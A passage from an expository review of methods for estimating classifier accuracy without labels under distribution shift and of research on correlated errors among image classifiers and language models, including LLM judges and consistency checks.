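Lee and colleagues found something similar in experiments with their simplified models, where disagreement followed a clear line on Camelyon17 and a corrupted version of ImageNet but error did not. They attribute this to a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. Baek and colleagues had found no agreement line on Camelyon17 with deep networks, so whether the check gives a warning can depend on the models as well as the data.

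Other label-free methods have a similar weakness. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that they commonly assume a shift changes which inputs occur but not the correct label for a given input. This assumption is unsafe in the cases the paper considers, where the population changes and data quality also falls.

Models with higher accuracy on familiar data can have lower accuracy on shifted data. Teney and colleagues (2022) report this in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution). In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that this can happen when some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many "nuisance" features unrelated to the correct label. To fit the wrong labels, a model has to distinguish those examples from correctly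 labelled ones, and it can use nuisance features to do so. This may do little harm while those features vary as they did in training, but a shift can make them cause errors. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a linear classifier's error after a shift must then be large. They add that simple shortcuts in the data can have the same effect, by leading a model to neglect the more complex features that really indicate the label.

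If the team's classifiers were in this situation, the one with the best old test score would be one of the worst in the new setting. ALine-S would not help, because a rising agreement line always gives the highest estimate to the model with the highest accuracy on the familiar data.

### A comparison across 29 datasets

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten label-free methods using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset and method, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the method's scores for the models and the models' true accuracies. Their "agreement" method comes from Baek and colleagues. The table compares it with ATC and with COTT, which measures how much a model's predictions on the shifted data differ from the mix of labels in the familiar data.

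| Shifted data | Agreement | ATC | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.990 |
| RxRx1 | 0.979 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renderings) | 0.926 | 0.742 | 0.885 |
| PACS | 0.909 | 0.708 | 0.636 |
| DomainNet (six picture styles) | 0.433 | 0.841 | 0.874 |
| CelebA (hair colour, blond men only) | 0.162 | 0.392 | −0.825 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays, ill women only) | −0.530 | 0.052 | −0.853 |
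| Camelyon17 | −0.637 | 0.296 | 0.668 |
| Average over all 29 datasets | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Agreement was best or tied for best on 12 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. But because it failed badly on a few, its average was about the same as ATC's. On Camelyon17 and CheXpert, agreement tended to rank worse models above better ones.

The good result on PACS contrasts with the earlier one, in which disagreement between retrained networks greatly underestimated their error. The training data may partly explain the difference, because Yu and colleagues trained on three of the four styles and tested on the remaining one, whereas Jiang and colleagues trained on a single style. Ranking models is also easier than estimating their error.

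Yu and colleagues also checked whether the method depends on calibration. The models were badly calibrated on ImageNet-R and worse on RxRx1, but the rank correlations were still 0.926 and 0.979 respectively. So the method can rank models well even when the condition in Jiang and colleagues' theorem fails, though the underlying disagreement rates may not have been close to the error.

High rank correlations are also weaker evidence that agreement is useful than they appear. ALine-S converts every model's familiar accuracy with the same line, so if the line rises, the models keep the order of their familiar accuracy. On datasets where accuracy is on the line, sorting the models by familiar accuracy would do almost as well. The benchmark did not include familiar accuracy among its ten methods, so it's hard to tell how much agreement adds to the ranking. Agreement is more useful for estimating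 how far accuracy has fallen, which rank correlation does not measure.

The benchmark also raises doubts about earlier tests of such methods, which most often used artificial corruptions. Nine of the ten methods had a rank correlation above 0.7 on corrupted CIFAR-10, but none reached 0.7 on iWildCam, CelebA or TerraInc, another set of wildlife photographs. Some earlier papers also compared only models with the same design, where results above 0.95 are common, but a team choosing between models will usually have several designs.

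All the methods did poorly on CelebA and two other datasets built around a misleading clue. In CelebA's training pictures, most blond people are women, so classifiers learn to use sex as a clue to hair colour and often label blond men as not blond with high confidence. Networks that learn the same clue make the same mistake, so neither their confidence nor their agreement reveals it.

### Methods that need only one model

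ATC relies on a model's confidence, which can be high even when its answers are wrong. Deng and colleagues add a second signal, dispersity, which is how evenly the model's answers are spread over the categories. If a classifier confidently answers "dog" for nearly every picture in a varied collection, many of those answers are probably wrong.

They combine the two signals in one score. A table of the model's probabilities, P, has one row per input and one column per category. The score is

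‖P‖* / √(min(n, k) · n)

where n is the number of inputs, k is the number of categories, and ‖P‖*, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the table's singular values. Singular values measure how strongly the rows vary along separate directions, so the sum is large only if the model is confident and gives varied answers. For four pictures and two categories, a model that is certain of "dog" for two pictures and of "cat" for the other two scores 1. One that is certain of "dog" every time scores 0.71, and one that always gives each answer 50% scores 0.5.

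Deng and colleagues compared this score with 11 others that also need only one model. When ranking models, its average rank correlation with accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.76 for ATC. On Camelyon17, the correlation was 0.77 for this score and 0.11 for ATC.

ODP-Bench reports a much weaker result for the nuclear norm, whose rank correlation averages 0.46 across 29 datasets, well below agreement and ATC. The two studies differ even on the same images, with Deng and colleagues reporting 0.94 for ImageNetV2 and Yu and colleagues 0.26. They used different collections of models, and the gap may arise because some training recipes change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy much. Whatever the reason, a team can't count on the score to rank its own classifiers as well as it ranked those in the original study.

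The score also depends on the categories being reasonably balanced. If 95% of the team's new pictures show dogs, even a perfect classifier would have low dispersity. In tests on deliberately unbalanced data, the score became less reliable when the rarest category was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. To convert the score into an accuracy, the team would also need other data on which accuracy is known, such as corrupted copies of its labelled pictures.

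### Using a foundation model as the reference

A model's confidence and its agreement with similar models can both miss errors that come from the models' shared training data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the model under test with a foundation model, such as CLIP, trained on much broader data.

CLIP's raw probabilities are nearly equal for all categories, so the FRAP method first rescales them to match the confidence of the model under test as closely as possible on the unlabelled data. It then averages the two models' probabilities for each input, giving more weight to the more confident model, and uses the result in place of a label. Finally, it scores how well the model under test matches this average on each input, and counts inputs that score below a threshold as errors. It sets the threshold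 using labelled familiar data.

Over 18 test sets, FRAP's estimates of the error rate were off by an average of 6.53 percentage points with CLIP as the reference, compared with 6.72 for COTT, the next best method. Using another foundation model, SigLIP, as the reference raised FRAP's average to 7.32, a larger change than its lead over COTT. The comparison included direct agreement but not ALine. A weakness of FRAP is that its stand-in label is partly made from the answer it is meant to check, so when the model under test is wrong but very confident, it pulls the label towards its own mistake.

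### Bounding the error with a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second model, called a critic, instead of looking for one that resembles the model under test. They train this critic to agree with the model under test on familiar data and disagree with it as much as possible on the shifted data. The disagreement discrepancy is the critic's disagreement rate on the shifted data minus its rate on the familiar data.

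The correct labels also have such a discrepancy. A model's disagreement with the correct labels is its error, so their discrepancy is the amount by which the model's error rises after the shift. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct labels, then

shifted error ≤ familiar error + critic's discrepancy

apart from a margin for the limited number of inputs. Suppose the team's new classifier has 5% error on the old pictures, and a critic disagrees with it on 3% of the old pictures and 28% of the new ones. The classifier's error on the new pictures is then at most 5% + 25% = 30%.

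The critic gives the team an upper limit on the classifier's error, which ordinary agreement cannot provide, because it searches for other answers that are consistent with the familiar data. But the limit holds only if the correct labels do not depart from the classifier's answers more sharply than the critic's answers do, and the team cannot verify that without labels. A critic that could learn anything would copy the classifier on every old picture and contradict it on every new one, making the limit useless. Restricting the critic, for instance to a new final layer on top of the classifier's existing activations, lowers the limit but raises the risk that the true error exceeds it.

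## Surveys of shared errors among released models

Many of the experiments so far compared networks that researchers had trained for the purpose, but testers often have to work with models that other people built. To study those, researchers collect many released models' answers to the same labelled questions, often from public leaderboards, and count the mistakes the models share. These surveys can show that two models fail on the same questions but not why, because released models differ in design, size and training data all at once, and developers rarely disclose everything about how they made them.

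### Image classifiers

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, the two classifiers in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the test images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%.

"Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse" examines why ImageNet's test images remained informative after years of reuse. If developers try many models on the same images and keep the best, the winner may just happen to suit those images. Yet when researchers collected new test images, the newer, higher-scoring models still came out ahead. Similarity helps explain this because, if models make mostly the same mistakes, an unusually easy set of test images raises all their scores by about the same amount, so one model is less likely to win by luck.

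Mania and colleagues calculated how many models developers could test on 50,000 images with at most a 5% risk that any score would be off by more than one percentage point. The standard calculation, which ignores similarity between models, guarantees that limit for about 257,000 models. Accounting for the observed similarity raises this number about fourfold. Both figures assume that developers choose the models before seeing any results, which they rarely do.

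The survey also shows how much images differ in difficulty. All 66 classifiers were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%. If every classifier had the average accuracy of 75.6% and erred independently, there would be almost no images that all 66 got right. If the classifiers instead erred independently only on the images where they disagree, two classifiers would both be right or both be wrong on about 72% of all images, which accounts for over a third of the gap between 62% and 85%. The images where they disagree also vary in difficulty, so difficulty could explain more of the gap.

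### Language models

Kim and colleagues used two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One, from the company Hugging Face, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which have ten options. The other, Stanford's HELM, supplied the 71 models mentioned earlier. They fitted a regression to all pairs of models to separate the influences on how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err. The table gives each effect in percentage points. Its last row adds up the regression's terms for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

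| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer when both err | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Effect of having the same base architecture | +7.6 | – |
| Effect of both being more accurate | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On HELM, how often two models made the same errors depended much more on their accuracy than on whether they had the same developer. Two strong models from different companies may therefore make more similar errors than two mediocre models from the same company. Some pairs also made similar errors although their developers have announced no connection. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, for example, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

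Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, using CAPA, their chance-corrected measure of agreement. They took 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, sorted them into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with others in its group. They left out pairs from the same developer, since one model might derive from the other. The trend appeared on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. It was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and models with unusual architectures seemed to show it too. These models are now well behind the best available, so the surveys do not show whether the trend has continued.

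Similarity also distorts the results when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The average correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models it marked was 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because more accurate models should score higher and also tend to resemble an accurate judge. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers as correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama's accuracy was 51% and Qwen2.5-7B's was 41%.

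Kim and colleagues found that judges instead understate the accuracy of models stronger than themselves, because they mark a correct answer as wrong if they would have answered incorrectly. The team could therefore underestimate a better new classifier if it used an older classifier's answers in place of labels.

High agreement among several models does not show that their answers are correct. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) compared three language models that diagnosed students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring conversations. On 100 examples, the models' chance-corrected agreement with one another (kappa) was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with the labels human experts settled on was only 0.52 to 0.60. A tester who saw only the agreement among the models would have had good reason to trust their answers.

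### Forecasts and numerical estimates

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. The error correlations for the three pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77.

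The models might have seen some of the outcomes in their training data, so Spiro flagged the 154 questions on which all three models were right and gave a probability above 95% or below 5%. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78. This makes it unlikely that leaked answers explain the result, though the check can miss outcomes that only one or two models had seen, and it also removes questions that were just easy.

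A bigger problem is that the outcome is part of every model's error, which creates a correlation even between unrelated forecasters. Suppose half the questions resolve "yes", and two forecasters each pick a probability between 0 and 1 completely at random. The variance of the outcomes is 1/4 and the variance of each forecaster's picks is 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

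That is almost the figure Spiro found. He concludes that the three models act as a single oracle with noise, but the correlation alone does not show this. He also cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which is a fair comparison only if the earlier research calculated errors the same way on similar questions. Correlating the models' forecasts separately for questions that resolved "yes" and those that resolved "no" would be a better test. Kim and colleagues' third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, has the same weakness, because they subtracted the same human rating from every model's rating.

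There is better evidence that the models share a bias. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, largely avoid the problem. They asked 15 models to estimate unusual quantities and measured each error in powers of ten. Across 529 questions, two models' average errors had a correlation of 0.83. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which by itself makes errors correlate. Removing this trend and limiting the influence of extreme questions lowered the correlation only to between 0.60 and 0.69, so the models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction.

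Pooling answers therefore helped very little. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers to each question had shared no error, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Mixing answers from five models of similar accuracy gave 6.6% less error than pooling each model's answers separately, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

### Why models might share errors

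Models can share errors without having learned anything from each other or from the same sources.

Two unrelated models can have an error consistency above zero because some questions are harder than others. Suppose both are always right on the easy half of a test and right 60% of the time on the hard half, so each has 80% accuracy. They are both right or both wrong on 76% of the questions. The usual formula gives an expected agreement of 68%, so their error consistency is 0.25.

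**Models choose some wrong options more often than others.** If models that miss a question choose its three wrong options 75%, 20% and 5% of the time, two models that both miss it and choose independently would give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time (0.75² + 0.20² + 0.05²). Kim and colleagues found the same figure on HELM. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) supports the idea that wrong answers follow a pattern. It estimated the abilities of 189 models from only their wrong answers to 31,554 questions, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking based on all their answers. Models of similar ability therefore tend to choose similar wrong options, which could partly explain why accurate models share more errors.

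**Some labels are wrong.** If 5% of the answers in a key were wrong, two perfect models would each score 95% and give the same answer to every question they were marked wrong on. Label errors account for more of a better model's apparent mistakes, so they too could make errors look more alike as accuracy rises. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key and found possible errors in 5.5% of questions. Removing those questions changed the models' average error on a question by only 5.3%, so label errors were not the main cause there.

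Language models are trained on much of the same public text, and may reproduce the same misconceptions from it. None of these surveys directly measures how much the models' training data overlaps.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not adjust for question difficulty or tempting wrong answers. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. This suggests that difficulty does not drive the relationship between similarity and capability, but it does not remove the effect of mixing easy and hard questions in one test.

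Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same kind of leaderboard data with difficulty included. (Nikhil Garg worked on both this study and Kim and colleagues' survey.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that a model gets an item right is

Φ(a · θ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, and a is how strongly success on the item depends on ability. Φ is the bell-curve function behind the probit scale. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method also allows for tempting wrong options. They then measured how far models' remaining errors correlated.

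The correlations shrank substantially on both leaderboards, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Taken at face value, this would mean much of the similarity in the earlier surveys came from the questions.

But difficulty is hard to separate from similarity, because researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models in a sample share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found hardly any correlation after they adjusted for difficulty. As they added other developers' models, which got some of the same questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. The same happened with 40 random forests (ensembles of decision trees) that predicted people's incomes.

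Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of question and model characteristics can explain away any pattern of shared errors, so an adjusted correlation near zero does not prove independence. On HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or the sample was too uniform to reveal their similarity. On the more varied Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two clusters that matched developer or model family better than subject strengths, which they take as evidence of some real similarity.

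Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what each model's skill and each question's difficulty would explain. The largest such pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, mostly in one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose "A" in 81% of its replies. Ali then reordered the answer options and counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four positions.

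Only a borderline pattern remained, and it disappeared when he removed one model from each of two pairs of nearly identical models, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The test could easily have missed a moderate effect. In simulations, it detected a second skill half as strong as the first only about a fifth of the time. It also recorded only whether answers were right, so it could not detect when models chose the same wrong option.

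The table summarises what each survey adjusts for. A wrong label makes a question look hard, so adjusting for difficulty also removes some of the effect of label errors.

| Survey | Hard questions | Tempting wrong options | Wrong labels | Shared origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania and colleagues | No | Counts only right or wrong | No | No |
| Goel and colleagues | Brief check | No | No | Omits pairs from one developer |
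| Kim and colleagues | No | No | No | Estimates effects of developer and architecture |
| Spiro | No | No options | No | No |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Only the size of the true answer | No options | Checks the key | Compares model families |
| Jo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | Examines clusters |
| Ali | Yes | Counts only right or wrong | Indirectly | Removes near-duplicates |

These explanations could account for much of the overall level of shared errors, and perhaps for its rise with accuracy. They are less likely to explain why models from the same developer or with the same architecture share more errors than other pairs, because all the pairs answered the same questions and the regression controls for the models' accuracy.

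If all five older classifiers fail on a picture, the new one will probably fail on it too, whether the picture is hard or the classifiers have learned the same mistake. The cause of the shared failures matters more when the team wants a second classifier to catch the first one's errors. A classifier with a different origin can help if the errors come from shared training, but it will help much less if the pictures are hard for every available classifier.

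### Predicting shared errors from unrelated answers

All the surveys above need labels to find shared errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether a distance between models, measured without labels, could predict which ones make the same errors. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended chat prompts and compared the models' writing using a file compressor.

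A compressor shortens text by exploiting patterns it has already met. If two answers have similar wording and structure, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. For answers x and y, the distance is

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

where C is the compressed size and xy is the two answers joined together. If x and y compress to 400 and 500 bytes, and to 750 bytes together, the distance is (750 − 400)/500 = 0.7.

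Two answers can also seem close just because they have similar lengths or use similar characters. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes (roughly, the characters) within each answer, measured the distances again, and used regression to remove whatever the shuffled distances could predict. What remains reflects the order of the text. Their baseline was semantic distance, which compares the meanings of the answers.

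They then tested the models on ten sets of questions with known answers. For each pair of models, they looked at the cases where at least one was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They estimated the matches expected by chance partly from the other 36 models' wrong answers to each question, to adjust for wrong options that many models choose. The table gives the average rank correlation between each distance and shared errors. A negative value means that more distant models shared fewer errors.

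| Held fixed | Compression score | Semantic distance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy and the other distance | −0.22 | +0.16 |

The correlation for the compression score was negative on all ten sets of questions when accuracy and semantic distance were held fixed. The chance estimate does not adjust for some questions being harder than others, but difficulty is unlikely to explain this result because every pair answered the same questions. The score therefore seems to contain some information about shared errors that semantic distance does not.

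The score is only a weak predictor of shared errors, though. A rank correlation of −0.22 would put about 57% of comparisons between pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation weakened to −0.13 and −0.11 with two stronger measures of meaning as the baseline. It strengthened to between −0.25 and −0.28 when Tieman and Markou removed each model's general tendencies, leaving only what was specific to each pair. The score predicted less well with the common compressors gzip and bzip2. Without the shuffling step, greater distance went with slightly more shared errors instead of fewer.

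Even a weak predictor can help choose a panel of models. Tieman and Markou used the compression score to pick varied groups of five, and compared them with groups of similar accuracy. Under majority vote, the varied groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the other groups, and 72.4 correct answers, compared with 71.6. Picking the groups required only the chat answers, but a tester would still need labels to know whether the models were accurate enough to use. The score cannot estimate a model's error rate, because a model that writes very differently from the others may be more or less accurate than they are.

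## Consistency checks: finding shared errors without labels

Agreement between two models can hide shared errors, but some of those errors produce visible contradictions. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they must both be wrong about the same claim, and the tester doesn't need to know which. Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to prove that two models share errors. In their setup, a simple form of one model checking another, both models judge the same list of claims as true or false.

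### What determines false agreement

False agreement means that both models accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and FA the share that both accept. If the errors were independent, FA would be p₁p₂. The covariance of the errors is the amount by which FA exceeds this, and the correlation r is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives

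FA = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The table applies the formula to pairs of equally accurate models.

| Error rate of each model | Correlation | False agreement if independent | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 4% | 7.2% |
| 15% | 0.3 | 2.3% | 6.1% |
| 2% | 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.63% |
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.04% | 0.43% |
| 1.5% | 0.3 | 0.02% | 0.47% |

Improving accuracy reduces shared errors more than lowering the correlation between errors when models are mediocre, but lowering the correlation can help more when they are already very accurate. If two models each have an error rate of 20%, cutting both rates by a quarter helps more than cutting the correlation by a third. The correlation would have to fall from 0.3 to 0.13 to have the same effect. If both error rates are 2%, cutting the correlation by a third helps slightly more, because independent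 errors that rare would almost never coincide.

A more diverse partner model can increase false agreement. If a tester replaces one of the two models in the first row with one that accepts 30% of false claims, and the correlation falls to 0.2, false agreement still rises to 9.7%.

The error rates alone also set limits:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

If two models each have an error rate of 20%, their false agreement can range from 0% to 20%, reaching 20% when they make exactly the same errors. The lower limit is above zero only if the error rates add up to more than 100%. For example, two models that each accept 70% of false claims must both accept at least 40% of them. Such high rates occur because some language models accept almost any claim. A tester needs labels to calculate either limit.

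### The consistency floor

Gorbett and colleagues find a lower limit on false agreement without using labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask both models about each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The share of pairs on which this happens is the lower limit, called the consistency floor.

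Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. If both models flip on the same pair, their answers look the same, without labels, as those of two models that are right.

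Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a higher minimum rate of false agreement from the answers alone. When both models accept one claim and reject its opposite, their answers are the same whichever claim is true, so the agreement could be correct or a shared error. For the same reason, the only guaranteed upper limit is the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim. If that happened in 90 of the 100 pairs, the rate of false agreement could be anywhere from 6% to 90%. Methods that assume independent errors give narrower estimates, but they can count shared errors as correct answers.

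### What the floor catches

The study covers 15 open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download, from five families, including Llama and Qwen. The models have 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights. The claims come from five datasets: short facts, answers to trick questions, questions about a passage, pairs of texts in which one may imply the other, and film reviews.

Gorbett and colleagues obtained two judgements from each model about whether a claim was true. The first was the model's written answer, "yes" or "no". The second came from a linear probe, a simple classifier that they trained on labelled claims to tell true from false using the model's internal activations. "Mass-mean" probes use the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and "logistic" probes use logistic regression, a standard way to fit a classifier.

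The table shows how much of the false agreement the floor caught on the four datasets where they could construct opposites without labels.

| Source of the judgement | Short facts | Passage questions | Implied texts | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Written answers, adjusted for saying yes too often | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Mass-mean probe trained on one claim per pair | 81% | 20% | 46% | 32% |
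| Mass-mean probe trained on both claims | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |

The floor counted most of the false agreement in unadjusted written answers, partly because the models answered yes too often. A model that accepts everything contradicts itself on every pair, so the floor would count all of its false agreements with a similar model. To adjust for this, the researchers made each model accept the same share of claims as its probe did.

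Training on both claims of each pair teaches a probe to give opposite answers to opposite claims, whether or not those answers are correct. On passage questions, both probes reversed their answers for the opposite claim in 73% of their false agreements, and the floor, which is the lower bound on shared errors, detected only 5%. A well-trained model that rarely contradicts itself will have a floor near zero however often it is wrong. A floor of zero is therefore weak evidence that two models don't share errors, although a floor of 6% proves that they do.

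### Accuracy and independence

After the adjustment, pairs of written answers falsely agreed on 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.1% for mass-mean probes. The formula explains the difference.

| | Written answers | Mass-mean probes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy. Their errors were no more independent than those in written answers, with average correlations of 0.28 and 0.25 respectively. The probes also had the advantage of training on labelled claims, while the models answered without such training. Disagreement between probes still exposed only about two fifths of the more accurate probe's errors.

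Pairing models from different families, a common recommendation, had little effect on false agreement. With mass-mean probes, it lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so reducing it modestly has little effect. Some models that appeared only in mixed-family pairs were also less accurate. When Gorbett and colleagues left those models out, mixing families still reduced false agreement by at most about one percentage point.

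The choice of individual models mattered far more, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets. Picking the pair with the least correlated errors worked poorly, because such pairs tended to contain weak models. On passage questions, that pair had 12.8% false agreement, compared with 6.3% for the best pair.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found a similarly small effect of family. Error correlations averaged 0.44 for pairs of judges from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. The panel contained only two same-family pairs, so this is weak evidence on its own. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges they tested, including judges from different companies. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding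 that accuracy can matter more than a shared developer.

### Finding the errors that remain

The floor is a lower bound on the number of shared errors, but it can't identify the consistent ones. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector that takes the claims both probes accept and ranks them by how likely they are to be false.

They score such rankings by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen false agreement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

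| Method | Labelled data for the detector | Mass-mean probes | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | Same dataset | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Confidence of the less certain probe | None | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Trained detector | Other datasets | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The confidence score needs no labelled examples of shared errors, but the probes that produce it were trained on labelled claims. A tester without labels from the new setting would do better to use the probes' confidence than a detector trained in another setting. Some of the transferred detectors ranked claims worse than chance.

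When Gorbett and colleagues took the most suspicious tenth of the agreed claims, 31% to 48% were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. An AUROC of 0.82 therefore does not mean that 82% of the flagged claims are false. Flagging claims this way would make human review more efficient, but most of the reviewed claims would still be correct.

A detector that used only the better model's activations did slightly better than one that combined both models' activations, and logistic probes trained only to recognise true claims scored 0.90. The errors that two weak probes share do not seem to have a distinctive pattern, and the best way to find them is to use a more accurate probe.

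### Beyond true-or-false claims

All these results concern fixed claims with two possible answers. Most requests to a language model, such as to write a report or a program, have no opposite. Even for factual claims, a tester would have to write the opposites, and if both claims in a badly written pair were true, the floor would include correct answers as errors.

Models can also misread negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) took prompts that models had answered correctly and negated them, so that the original answer no longer fitted. The models changed their answers in only 29% to 63% of cases, depending on the model, and recent models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 had the same problem. If models also make this mistake when judging claims, a model may contradict itself because it ignored the word "not", rather than because it has a false belief about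 the subject.

Shared errors may be rarer when models write their own answers, because wrong answers can differ. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, estimates how often a panel of M models will unanimously give the same wrong answer as

(chance that all M are wrong) × sᴹ

where s is the probability that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer. On true-or-false claims, s is 1. If four models are all wrong on 20% of questions and s is 0.5, they give the same wrong answer on only about 1.3%.

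In Liu's tests, panels were unanimously wrong on none of 60 competition mathematics problems, 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14.3% of ten-option general knowledge questions. The science figure may be low partly because the models were often close to guessing, and guesses rarely coincide. Their pooled answers were right on 37% of the science questions, which had four options each.

### Other checks that need no labels

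The consistency floor extends an earlier method for testing a single model. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for sets of answers that cannot all be right. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. They also tested Leela, a chess program much stronger than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns should not change who is winning, but in one position it changed Leela's estimate of the winning chances by 69%.

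Several kinds of check now avoid labels, but they prove different things.

| Check | Warning sign | What the sign proves | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency floor | Two models both accept a claim and its opposite | They share an error | Consistent mistakes |
| Related questions to one model | Its answers conflict | At least one answer is wrong | Consistent mistakes |
| Rewording | The answer changes | At least one answer is wrong | Mistakes repeated in every wording |
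| Disagreement alarm | Two models disagree too often | At least one is less accurate than required | Shared mistakes |
| Repeated sampling | A model's answers vary | At least one answer is wrong | Mistakes the model keeps repeating |
| A second model's surprise | It finds the answer improbable | Nothing | Shared mistakes |

These proofs require questions with one correct answer and rewordings that really preserve the meaning.

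Checking whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent can help rank models as well as expose errors. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) checked whether forecasting systems built from language models followed ten rules of probability. One rule is that the chance of A times the chance of B if A happens must equal the chance of both. On one set of questions, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error. For the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlation was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on another.

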